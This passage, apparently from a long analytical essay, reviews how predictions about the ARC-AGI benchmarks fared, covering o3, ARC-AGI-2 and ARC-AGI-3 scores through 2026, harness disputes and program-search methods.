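When ARC-AGI-2 came out, ARC Prize updated Chollet's forecast for o3, estimating that the high setting might score 15% to 20% at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle.

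The o3 model that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was different from the one it demonstrated in December. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, added image processing, and given it less computing power per question. OpenAI had not trained the new model directly on ARC puzzles, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are public.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, compared with 75.7% for the preview. On ARC-AGI-2, the released model scored 1.9% at low and 2.9% at medium.

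The high setting returned answers for only 15 of the 120 semi-private puzzles and got one of them right (6%). ARC Prize left these runs off its leaderboard because the puzzles the model answered first tended to be the easy ones, which would have inflated its score.

Chollet was therefore right about o3 by a wide margin. His forecast was about the December preview at full power, and the closest thing to a result for that system is the estimate of 15% to 20%, which is still well under 30%. The result also supports his judgment that o3 wasn't AGI, at least by the test he had proposed, because his team had quickly produced puzzles on which the average person did about twenty times as well as the best public model.

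### From 3% to 95.8%

That gap closed in a little over a year.

| Date | System | Score on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3, medium | 2.9% | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.03% | *ARC Prize 2025* |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | *ARC Prize 2025* |
| December 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | *ARC Prize 2025* |
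| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | ARC Prize |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | ARC Prize |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | ARC Prize |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | 91.25% | Faisal |

The contest entries and the commercial models ran under very different conditions. Contestants must submit a program that runs without internet access, so they can't call on a company's model. In 2025, 1,455 teams entered, with about $50 of computing power per submission. The winner, NVARC, spent about $0.20 per puzzle and scored 24%, eight times the score of the previous year's winning program on the new puzzles. The runner-up scored 16.53%.

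Companies could spend much more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per puzzle, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81. The startup Poetiq then built software that had Gemini repeatedly check and revise its answers, which raised its score to 54% and its cost about 38-fold, to $31 per puzzle. That was still cheaper than Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own slow-thinking version of the model, which scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

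In his December 2024 assessment, Chollet had also correctly predicted that the cost of this kind of performance would fall dramatically over the following months and years. Opus 4.5 got about nine times o3's estimated score on ARC-AGI-2, for about a twelfth of the latest estimate of what o3 had cost on the easier puzzles. Poetiq improved again within weeks. By 25 December 2025 its system had reached 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for less than $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). This result is weaker evidence than the scores in the table because it came from the public puzzles, which a model may have seen. Taken at face value, it beats the average person on accuracy and also on cost, which ARC Prize put at $17 per puzzle for its human testers.

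GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% in March 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a company blog and not the strongest source. By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had passed the 85% mark. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of model scores, gives 95.0% for GPT-6 in September and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November, a difference of one puzzle out of 120. GPT-6.2's score is also above the 95% that Chollet expected of a smart person.

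Scores on ARC-AGI-1 have reached a ceiling too. Ten models on the list, from three companies, have exactly the same score, 98.5%. The most likely explanation is that the last puzzle or two are ambiguous or have a faulty answer, though a blind spot shared by the models would produce the same result.

Cheaper and smaller models improved too. In August 2026 Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2, more than Opus 4.5 had scored eight months before. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash reached 78.1% in October. But not all recent models did well. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9% that same month, the same as o3 on its low setting a year and a half earlier.

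### The offline contest in 2026

ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 part with 91.25% on the private puzzles. Four teams passed 85% and shared a $150,000 bonus. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

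This result is in some ways more impressive than the commercial models' higher scores. Those models are secret, and their developers can spend as much as they like on them. ARC Prize also has to send its semi-private puzzles to the companies to test the models, so some puzzles could leak into later training data. Chen's system had no internet access and solved private puzzles that never leave the contest, and anyone can now inspect its code.

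The contestants also nearly caught up with the companies. In December 2025 the best contest entry was 30 points behind the best system built on a commercial model, and a year later the gap was less than five points. Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard after its makers trained it from scratch. That was higher than the 24% that won the contest a year before, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles.

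### How long the designers expected it to last

ARC-AGI-1 went unbeaten for about five years. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* reports that companies scaled up base LLMs 50,000-fold over that time with little effect on their scores. A commercial model passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in less than 15 months, and contestants did so under the contest's rules in about 20 months.

Knoop had made the clearest forecasts about timing, for the original puzzles. He was right that a score of 50% was likely by November 2024, since that year's winner scored 53.5%. But he was wrong that 85% would take at least three or four years. With enough computing power, o3 passed 85% six months after his forecast. It broke the contest's limits on hardware and secrecy, but contestants who kept to those limits passed 85% on a harder test after two and a half years.

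When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, it wrote, "Log-linear scaling is insufficient to beat ARC-AGI-2." Log-linear scaling means that the score rises by a fixed number of points each time computing power is multiplied by a fixed factor. ARC Prize said that matching human efficiency would require new ways of adapting at test time or novel AI systems. It did not predict when the benchmark would be beaten.

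The released o3 makes the narrow version of this claim look sensible. Going from low to medium reasoning about doubled its cost per puzzle and added one point to its ARC-AGI-2 score. If each further doubling added another point, o3 would need 82 more doublings to reach 85%, and one puzzle would cost many times the world's annual economic output.

The broad version is much harder to judge. The models that beat the test are, like o3, language models with a long chain of thought, but their makers don't publish how they trained them. One could call GPT-5.6 a novel system or a scaled-up o3, and there is no agreed way to decide.

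In December 2025, when the best verified score on ARC-AGI-2 was 54%, ARC Prize (2025) wrote in its analysis of that year's contest that the gap in accuracy was now mainly a matter of engineering, while the gap in efficiency still needed science and new ideas. It was right about accuracy, as commercial models scored above 85% within about six months. Its view of accuracy was also a change of position, because nine months earlier it had stressed that reaching AGI would take new ideas and that scale was not enough.

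The second half of the prediction looks too pessimistic, if efficiency means solving the puzzles within the contest's limits. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set out planned rules under which the bonus for passing 85% would carry over to 2027 if nobody earned it in 2026, but four teams earned it in one season. It is still unclear whether they needed new scientific ideas or only careful engineering. Reading the winners' code can answer that question, which is not possible for GPT-5.6.

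## ARC-AGI-3 and the claim that AI could not explore and learn as efficiently as people

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 could not measure how much experience a system needs to learn something new, because their static puzzles give every test-taker the same few examples and no way to get more. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026, consists of small video games. Players have to find out how each game works by trying things, so the number of moves they make measures how much experience they needed. ARC-AGI-3 was therefore the most direct test so far of the skeptics' central claim.

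### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The controls are some combination of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing happens until the player moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, easy enough that random moves sometimes complete it, and later levels combine what the player should have learned earlier. In a made-up game, for example, the left key might turn a pipe and a click might release water. After a few tries, the player notices that the level ends when a gray pool is full. A later level might have two pipes, with the left key turning whichever one the player clicked last.

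ARC Prize set up a small game studio and hired eleven developers to make the games. Like the puzzles, the games assume only the Core Knowledge priors, so they can't rely even on conventions such as green for "go". The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

Except in the tutorials, the designers required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. They had learned from a preview in the summer of 2025, after which ARC Prize concluded that some of its games were too easy to beat by random search. The AI lab Tufa Labs had won the preview contest with a score of 12.58%, using a small neural network that learned which moves would change the picture on the screen.

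About ten members of the public then tried each game at a testing center in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished every level on their first attempt. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation's technical paper, 486 people tried 414 candidate games. The final test has 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private.

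### How the scoring works

The score for a level compares the AI's moves with a human baseline.

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human moves}}{\text{AI moves}}\right)^2, \text{ up to a cap}$$

If the human baseline is 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count, so the score doesn't depend on how long a model reasons between them.

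The second level of a game counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. Suppose an AI matches the human baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many moves on the third, and gets stuck on the fourth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) / 21, or about 18%. The final score is the average over all the games.

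To limit costs, the official test stops a model once it has made five times as many moves on a level as the median human player. The AI that needed 100 moves would therefore have had to stop at 50 and scored nothing.

Soon after the launch, ARC Prize changed the human baseline, which had been the second-best of about ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck matter too much, because on at least one level a player who made the wrong choice early could no longer match the baseline. In April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median player who completed the level. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not drag down the score of an otherwise excellent game. Together the changes raised both human and AI scores by about half a point.

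The median was still the baseline in September, when the first model passed 85%. It describes a typical successful player because it excludes people who gave up on a level. Many did give up, and people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the 25 public games.

### What the designers said in advance

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.37%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.26%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25% and xAI's Grok-4.20 at 0%.

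Semafor reported at the time that Chollet thought any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress toward AGI. The technical paper defined beating the test as matching or exceeding the human baseline, averaged over private games the AI had never seen.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it controls what the model can remember between moves. In an interview for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, said that smarter models need less help from a harness and that "AGI is not going to need a harness at all". Chollet argued similarly that a true AGI should be able to solve the games without special help if ordinary people can.

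Lukas Donkers, the first game developer the ARC Prize Foundation hired for the project, told Push to Talk that people could be very confident AGI had not arrived while the test remained unsolved, but that solving it would not mean AGI had arrived. A high score therefore couldn't disprove the Foundation's position on AGI, though it could disprove what its staff believed about efficiency.

Donkers also gave a personal forecast, which he said was not the Foundation's view. He thought only a system "built from a completely new paradigm" would master the games, and that the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, probably wouldn't be the reason it succeeded. He did not expect a big AI company to solve the test by using more money and computing power.

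### From under 1% to 100%

In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common mistakes that ARC Prize found by examining 160 recordings of the two models playing, along with their written reasoning.

The most common failure was to notice what a move did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus had found by its sixth move that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target picture.

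The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a key-matching game as if it were Breakout, the arcade game in which the player breaks bricks by bouncing a ball off a paddle.

Finally, a model could win a level while misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus won the first level of one game in 37 moves while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. On the second level, it had to push shapes into matching outlines but kept clicking on the targets instead.

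The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* predicted that these findings would encourage critics who regard language models as pattern matchers without real understanding. That was a natural conclusion at the time, but the scores then rose faster than they had on either earlier test.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
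| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | — |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

All of these scores are for the semi-private games. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that the best verified score on 30 June was still 1.5%, by Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on 2 September, a little over five months after the launch.

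Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, both in November. The list shows each model's best score but not the harness used, so small differences between companies mean little. Cheaper models are still far behind. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which had done well on ARC-AGI-2, scored 5.81% on the games.

Contestants working offline made progress too. Tufa Labs, which won the 2025 preview, also won the 2026 contest on the games, with a score of 72.56% according to Faisal.

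Donkers was wrong about who would master the games, since a big company did it first. His forecast about the design is harder to judge because OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's architecture. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) and alignment, none of which is a new paradigm.

### The forecast about efficiency

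ARC Prize's own forecast that AI would keep needing more moves than people failed more clearly. In its September report on Astra, ARC Prize wrote that it had hypothesized before the launch that "action efficiency would remain a dividing line between humans and AI".

Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It kept notes on each game in a compact, code-like shorthand. ARC Prize said its hypothesis still held for brute-force programs, which try moves more or less blindly. But the pattern for leading models was closer to all-or-nothing. Once a model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as people do.

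ARC Prize described this forecast only after it had failed, so there is no dated statement from before the launch to check it against. But an organization has little reason to invent a mistaken forecast for itself, and this one fits the way it designed the test. It is also the skeptics' most telling failure, because they had said that people learn more efficiently than machines, and they had built the test and chosen the measure themselves.

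The result has limits. Astra played with the Provider Adapter harness, and the baseline includes only people who completed the level. Counting moves also leaves out the player's prior knowledge, which Chollet's formula takes into account. Someone could still argue that Astra needed few moves because it started each game with a great deal of knowledge.

Astra is more efficient than the typical successful player in moves but much less efficient in cost. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also calculated that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

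### The harness dispute

Companies mostly keep a reasoning model's chain of thought private and show customers only the reply that follows it. ARC Prize's original harness passed the visible reply on to the next move and discarded the private reasoning. Its instructions to the model included the words "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," so a model could leave notes for itself in its reply.

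Suppose a model works out on its twelfth move that a lever raises a bridge. It will still have this information on its thirteenth move if it writes it in its reply, but it may have to work it out again if it replies only with the key to press.

Even the notes were temporary, because the harness deleted the oldest messages once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 grids. In a long game, the model lost access to its own early moves.

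ARC Prize kept its harness simple so that it could test every company's model in the same way and avoid measuring the intelligence of the people who write harnesses. Chollet had similarly credited Deep Blue's chess to its engineers. Early tests with a harness from researchers at Duke University supported the second concern. On a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored zero without the Duke harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, which the researchers had not seen when they built the harness, the model scored zero with or without it.

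In July, OpenAI challenged this approach in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, the company looked through the model's games, then ran it with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarizes the record when it gets too long instead of deleting the oldest part. OpenAI reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and that the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

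Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said harnesses made for the benchmark were still off limits, but general settings available to every customer were fair. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies used different settings, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

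In March, Kamradt told Push to Talk that ARC Prize would accept anything a company built into its public service, as long as it served many uses and did not target the test. Retained reasoning and compaction meet that condition, so the higher scores count under the Foundation's original rule.

In September, ARC Prize began publishing two scores for Astra, one for each of two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own memory features, including retained private reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's testing policy is now to report the two scores separately and label each.

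With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, even with reasoning switched off. With the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% on the low setting to 62.7% on the maximum. It scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to reason in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

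Keeping the reasoning also made the test cheaper. Astra's best Standard run cost $26,098, about $7,000 more than its best run with the adapter. On the games it solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly.

### Comparing like with like

OpenAI's launch announcement compared GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used its own harness, but not that Sol had used a different one. Many news outlets repeated the comparison. The technology news site TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did so too.

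With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.78% and Astra scored 62.7%, an eightfold increase in less than two months that a change of harness can't explain. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol is the closest thing to a score with the adapter, but it comes from the public games, while Astra's 99.9% comes from the semi-private ones.

Even the two official scores from July may not be strictly comparable. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, part of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from the test setup.

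Astra's score on the Standard harness is better for comparing it with other models, provided that they all run under the same conditions. Its score with the adapter seems fairer for comparing it with people, because a person at the testing center remembers what they were thinking one move ago and how the game began.

The dispute also affects how to read the mistakes ARC Prize found in May. ARC Prize criticized GPT-5.5 for naming the right idea and then drifting through Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi without settling on one. A model that loses its private reasoning after every move might well behave like that, so the harness may have caused some of the drifting. The harness is less likely to explain Opus 4.7's mistakes, since Opus tended to hold on to a wrong theory for too long.

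### Was the scoring designed to give low marks?

Critics complained at the launch that ARC-AGI-3's scoring was too harsh. The baseline was close to the best human performance, squaring the ratio of the baseline's moves to the player's punished small inefficiencies, and a player got no credit for beating the baseline. A player who finished every level but took 50% more moves than the baseline would have scored 44%.

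ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) made an unfair comparison in the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that at least two people finished each game, while the AI figure is an average efficiency score. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's recordings that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a fair headline would have compared something like 48% with 0.26%.

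But the formula does not explain why the models did so badly. Because of the limit on moves, a model that finished every level as slowly as the test allowed would still score about 4%. GPT-5.5's 0.43% is roughly a tenth of that, so it finished at most about a tenth of the levels, counting later levels more heavily. It mostly failed to finish levels at all, which is also why replacing the second-best player with the median made little difference.

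Another complaint was that people see a picture while models receive a long string of symbols. ARC Prize had evidence against this complaint from the Duke experiment, in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game it received as text. Astra's results settle the matter, at least for the newest models.

The critics were right that a person could do well and still get a poor score, and OpenAI was right that the harness lowered its models' scores. Neither point shows that the models of early 2026 could explore and learn as efficiently as people. Sol's score tripled with better memory but was still below what OpenAI estimated the average tester would get.

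Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness is above that estimate. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of games, and ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which is harder. It wrote in its April paper that the public games are easier for both people and AI, but states in its current testing policy that they are harder than the semi-private ones.

### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

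ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, which fits Chollet's statement in March that a rapid rise would be real progress. ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and TNW quotes Knoop as writing, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Its main reason is that the games cover too little. Each has rules that always work the same way and a definite way to win, while real problems are often open-ended and much messier. Playing 135 small games well can't show that a system meets the Foundation's definition of AGI, which covers every skill a human can acquire. Astra has also not met the Foundation's stricter expectation that a future AGI should solve the games with the Standard harness.

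The Foundation already held this position in March, when Donkers said that mastering the games would not prove AGI. But its case that AGI has not been achieved is weaker than it was then. Kamradt had told Push to Talk that people could do these problems and AI could not, and that we therefore didn't have AGI. He called this a falsifiable claim, and its premise is now false. The Foundation now has to argue that its tests do not measure some important abilities.

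Leading models have now nearly mastered the first three ARC-AGI tests. Under the standard for AGI that Chollet proposed after o3, much depends on whether ARC Prize can design a fourth test that ordinary people find easy and the best models do not.

It has not yet published the design of that test, ARC-AGI-4. In its report on Astra, it said it was exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems, and open-ended innovation, which means coming up with something new without a fixed goal.

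Both would be a big departure from the earlier tests. Ordinary people can solve a grid puzzle or a small video game without training, but few can improve an AI system, so a test of self-improvement might not allow an easy comparison with the public. Open-ended innovation would be hard to score by counting moves because it has no winning position. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize aims to release a new version roughly once a year, which would put ARC-AGI-4 in about spring 2027.

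## The prediction that program search would be the way forward

Chollet and Knoop also predicted in June 2024 that progress on unfamiliar tasks, where larger language models failed, would come from systems that write a new program for each task. These systems would use a neural network to guide a search through many candidate programs.

Chollet wanted to combine deep learning with program search because each makes up for the other's weakness. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path* summarizes a 2025 talk in which he distinguished two kinds of abstraction. Deep learning quickly spots things that look alike, but only approximately. Programs capture things that work alike even when they look different. They are also exact, which matters for jobs such as sorting a list. He wanted a neural network to suggest promising building blocks and a symbolic search, which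 works with explicit rules or code, to assemble them into a program. The system would add useful pieces to a library, so it would get better at writing programs as it solved more problems. His and Knoop's company, Ndea, is trying to build this.

### A search on a small grid

Suppose a programming language has only four operations: mirror the grid left to right, flip it top to bottom, rotate it a quarter-turn clockwise, and change blue cells to red. A puzzle uses three-by-three grids. In its first example, the input has a blue cell in the top left corner and the output has a red cell in the top right corner.

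1. The computer lists every program of one or two operations. There are 4 + 16 = 20.
2. It runs all 20 on the first example, and four give the right output. Each of these changes the color and also either mirrors or turns the grid, in either order.
3. In the second example, a blue cell in the middle of the left edge becomes a red cell in the middle of the right edge. Turning the grid would put the cell on the top edge, so the two programs that turn it drop out.
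4. The remaining two programs do the same thing in a different order. The computer runs either one on the new grid and submits the result.

This works because the language is tiny. With 100 operations, there would be 10 billion possible five-step programs. If a neural network could look at the examples and narrow the choice to three likely operations at each step, there would be only 243. But if the network left out an operation the puzzle needs, the search couldn't succeed.

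A system that fully matched the forecast would adapt to each task, write its solution as an explicit program that it could run and check, and find that program by trying separate candidates. The methods that raised ARC scores usually did only some of these things.

### Training on the test puzzle

The ARChitects won the 2024 contest with a score of 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. They used test-time training, in which a model continues to learn while it takes the test. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but could not win a prize because it did not release its code, according to ARC Prize's technical report on ARC-AGI-2.

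Test-time training starts with a language model already trained on many ARC-like puzzles. For each new puzzle, the software makes extra examples from the three or so provided, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping their colors. It adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps to fit these examples, and the adjusted model then produces the answer grid.

The method adapts to each task, as Chollet expected. But it does so by making small, continuous adjustments to a network's parameters, not by choosing among separate programs, and nobody can read the changed parameters as a rule. The network also solves the task by itself instead of guiding a program search.

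NVARC, which won in 2025, moved even further from the forecast. According to NVIDIA, long reasoning would not fit within the contest's time limit, so the team used large models beforehand to generate a large number of practice puzzles. The small models that took the test only had to recognize and adapt patterns, and did not carry out a full program search.

### How o3 works

The o3 preview fitted the forecast better, if Chollet understood it correctly. He wrote on the day OpenAI announced it that its core mechanism "appears to be natural language program search and execution within token space". A chain of thought for a grid puzzle might include the steps "find the largest shape, move it to the corner, turn it red". Chollet treated such instructions as a program that the model both writes and carries out. He supposed that o3 explored many chains, with a second model judging which were worth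 continuing, much as a chess engine explores sequences of moves. He made clear that this was speculation.

He also saw a weakness in searching over instructions written in English. Running a Python program on the example pairs shows at once whether it works, but checking English instructions depends on a model's judgment, which may be poor on unfamiliar tasks.

OpenAI described a simpler method when it introduced o1 in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach a language model to reason at length before answering. Nat McAleese, a researcher there, wrote on the day of the o3 preview that o1 was just a language model trained this way, and that o3 came from scaling up the same training. On this account, the model writes a single chain of reasoning from beginning to end. If it abandons one idea and tries another, it does so because training rewarded chains in which it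 caught its own mistakes.

On ARC, OpenAI also ran o3 many times per puzzle and had to choose an answer from the results. This was a crude search, but it happened outside the model, and o3 had already scored 75.7% with only six runs.

We could not tell who is right from o3's output, because we would expect long chains with dead ends and corrections under both accounts. OpenAI's code would settle the question by showing whether a second model scored unfinished chains. Speed is weaker evidence. At the low setting, each run averaged 56,000 tokens and a puzzle took a little over a minute, or roughly 700 tokens per second. Commercial models in 2024 usually generated tokens several times more slowly, so o3 may have worked on several chains at once, or OpenAI may have used very fast hardware.

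Models that anyone can download and run are better evidence about what is possible. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one, R1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning that writes a single chain of thought with no separate search. R1 checks its work and starts again much as o1 does, so the account OpenAI's staff gave is technically plausible. But R1 scored only about 16% on ARC-AGI-1, so it doesn't show that a single chain was enough for o3's score.

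A year later, Chollet and his colleagues made a weaker claim about reasoning models in general, writing in *ARC Prize 2025* that a chain of thought "can be interpreted as a natural language program". As evidence that longer chains allow more checking, they compared two Google models on the same puzzle, which Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think with 138,000. Chollet's statement about o3 was a guess about its mechanism and could be wrong, but anyone can interpret any chain of thought as a program, whether or not a search produced it.

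### Refinement loops

In its analysis of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) identified the refinement loop as the year's main theme. In a refinement loop, a system repeatedly improves a candidate solution using feedback on how well it works. Poetiq's software for Gemini is an example.

Some refinement loops come close to what Chollet forecast. Jeremy Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, describes one that had xAI's Grok-4 write 30 sets of plain-English instructions for each puzzle. If none reproduced all the examples, the model revised each of the best five separately. If that failed too, it saw the best five together and wrote five more, for a maximum of 40. Berman had previously evolved Python programs in this way, and regained the top score by switching to English. The loop searches over explicit candidates, but the improvement came from giving up the formal language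 that made candidates easy to run and check.

Eric Pang kept Python and had the system build a library of reusable pieces as it went, which is the closest match to Chollet's plan. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer trained a language model on the records of its own program searches, so that it learned to search better. According to ARC Prize, this brought open-source models up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1.

ARC Prize used the same term for systems that do no discrete search. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters and revises its draft answer up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts from random parameter values and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, looking for the most compact way to encode the grids. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation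 puzzles.

CompressARC's success supports Chollet's theory that a solver generalizes by finding a short description of the examples. Its method fits the forecast less well, because it finds that description by gradually adjusting a network, with no branching search and no program in the ordinary sense. *ARC Prize 2025* avoids this difficulty by treating the network's parameters as the program.

### The original recipe on its own

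If explicit program search is the important ingredient, it should achieve something without a neural network. Case and Danger tested this in 2026 in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, using AlexNot, a system with no neural network.

AlexNot searches for the program that best compresses the example grids, meaning a short program that leaves few errors to correct. Its evolutionary search keeps the better programs, varies them and tests the results. Hand-written pattern detectors based on the Core Knowledge priors guide the search, in place of the neural guide that Chollet proposed.

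AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. That score would have placed around third in the 2025 contest, although the contest used private puzzles. AlexNot took 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle and cost $0.000035, while NVARC had spent about $0.20. It also did better than the small networks that learn without a language model. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, where puzzles often combine several rules. Programs are good at combining rules, so AlexNot's advantage is what one would expect from Chollet's argument.

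Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, and the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC alone had won the contest with 24.03%, though on a different hidden set. Case and Danger concluded that neural and symbolic methods work better together than alone. That is probably true here, but two solvers with different strengths usually do better together, whatever methods they use. Running two solvers side by side also differs from using a network to guide a search.

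The method works and is very cheap, but it scored far below the winner of the 2026 contest, which reached 91.25% under the contest's limits. Case and Danger themselves do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

### Writing a game down as a program

Not all of the 2026 entries wrote code. Tufa Labs won the first interim round for ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize closed on 30 June, with a system in which a small language model wrote and ran Python. The software turned the game into Python variables, and the model reasoned, ran code, made a move and looked at the result. The second and third prizes went to systems in which a model looked at a picture of the board and chose its next moves directly.

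Tufa Labs reported that its hand-built tools made its system worse, and that the gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images. One would expect the opposite if the hard part were designing the right search system. Tufa Labs later won the final contest on the games.

The winners' methods on ARC-AGI-2 are harder to classify. Faisal credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", but that phrase fits AlexNot and NVARC equally well and does not show whether Yi-Chia Chen's winning system searched for programs.

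The best evidence that explicit programs help comes from comparing two setups with the same model and games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with OpenAI's memory settings. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached 95.35% by having the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything it had seen, and plan its moves inside the program.

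Part of that gain came from giving the model a second try, at its highest reasoning setting, on any game where it scored below 80. More importantly, the harness changed several things at once. Sergey Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, raises the same problem with his own earlier agent. That agent wrote the game as a program, regularly simplified the program, and checked that it reproduced past observations exactly, so one could not tell from its score which of these mattered. Writing a program may help mainly because it lets the model find its mistakes.

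### Astra's symbolic notes

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra nearly mastered the games without being able to run code. ARC Prize looked at the notes Astra kept as it played and found that the model had made up a shorthand for each game.

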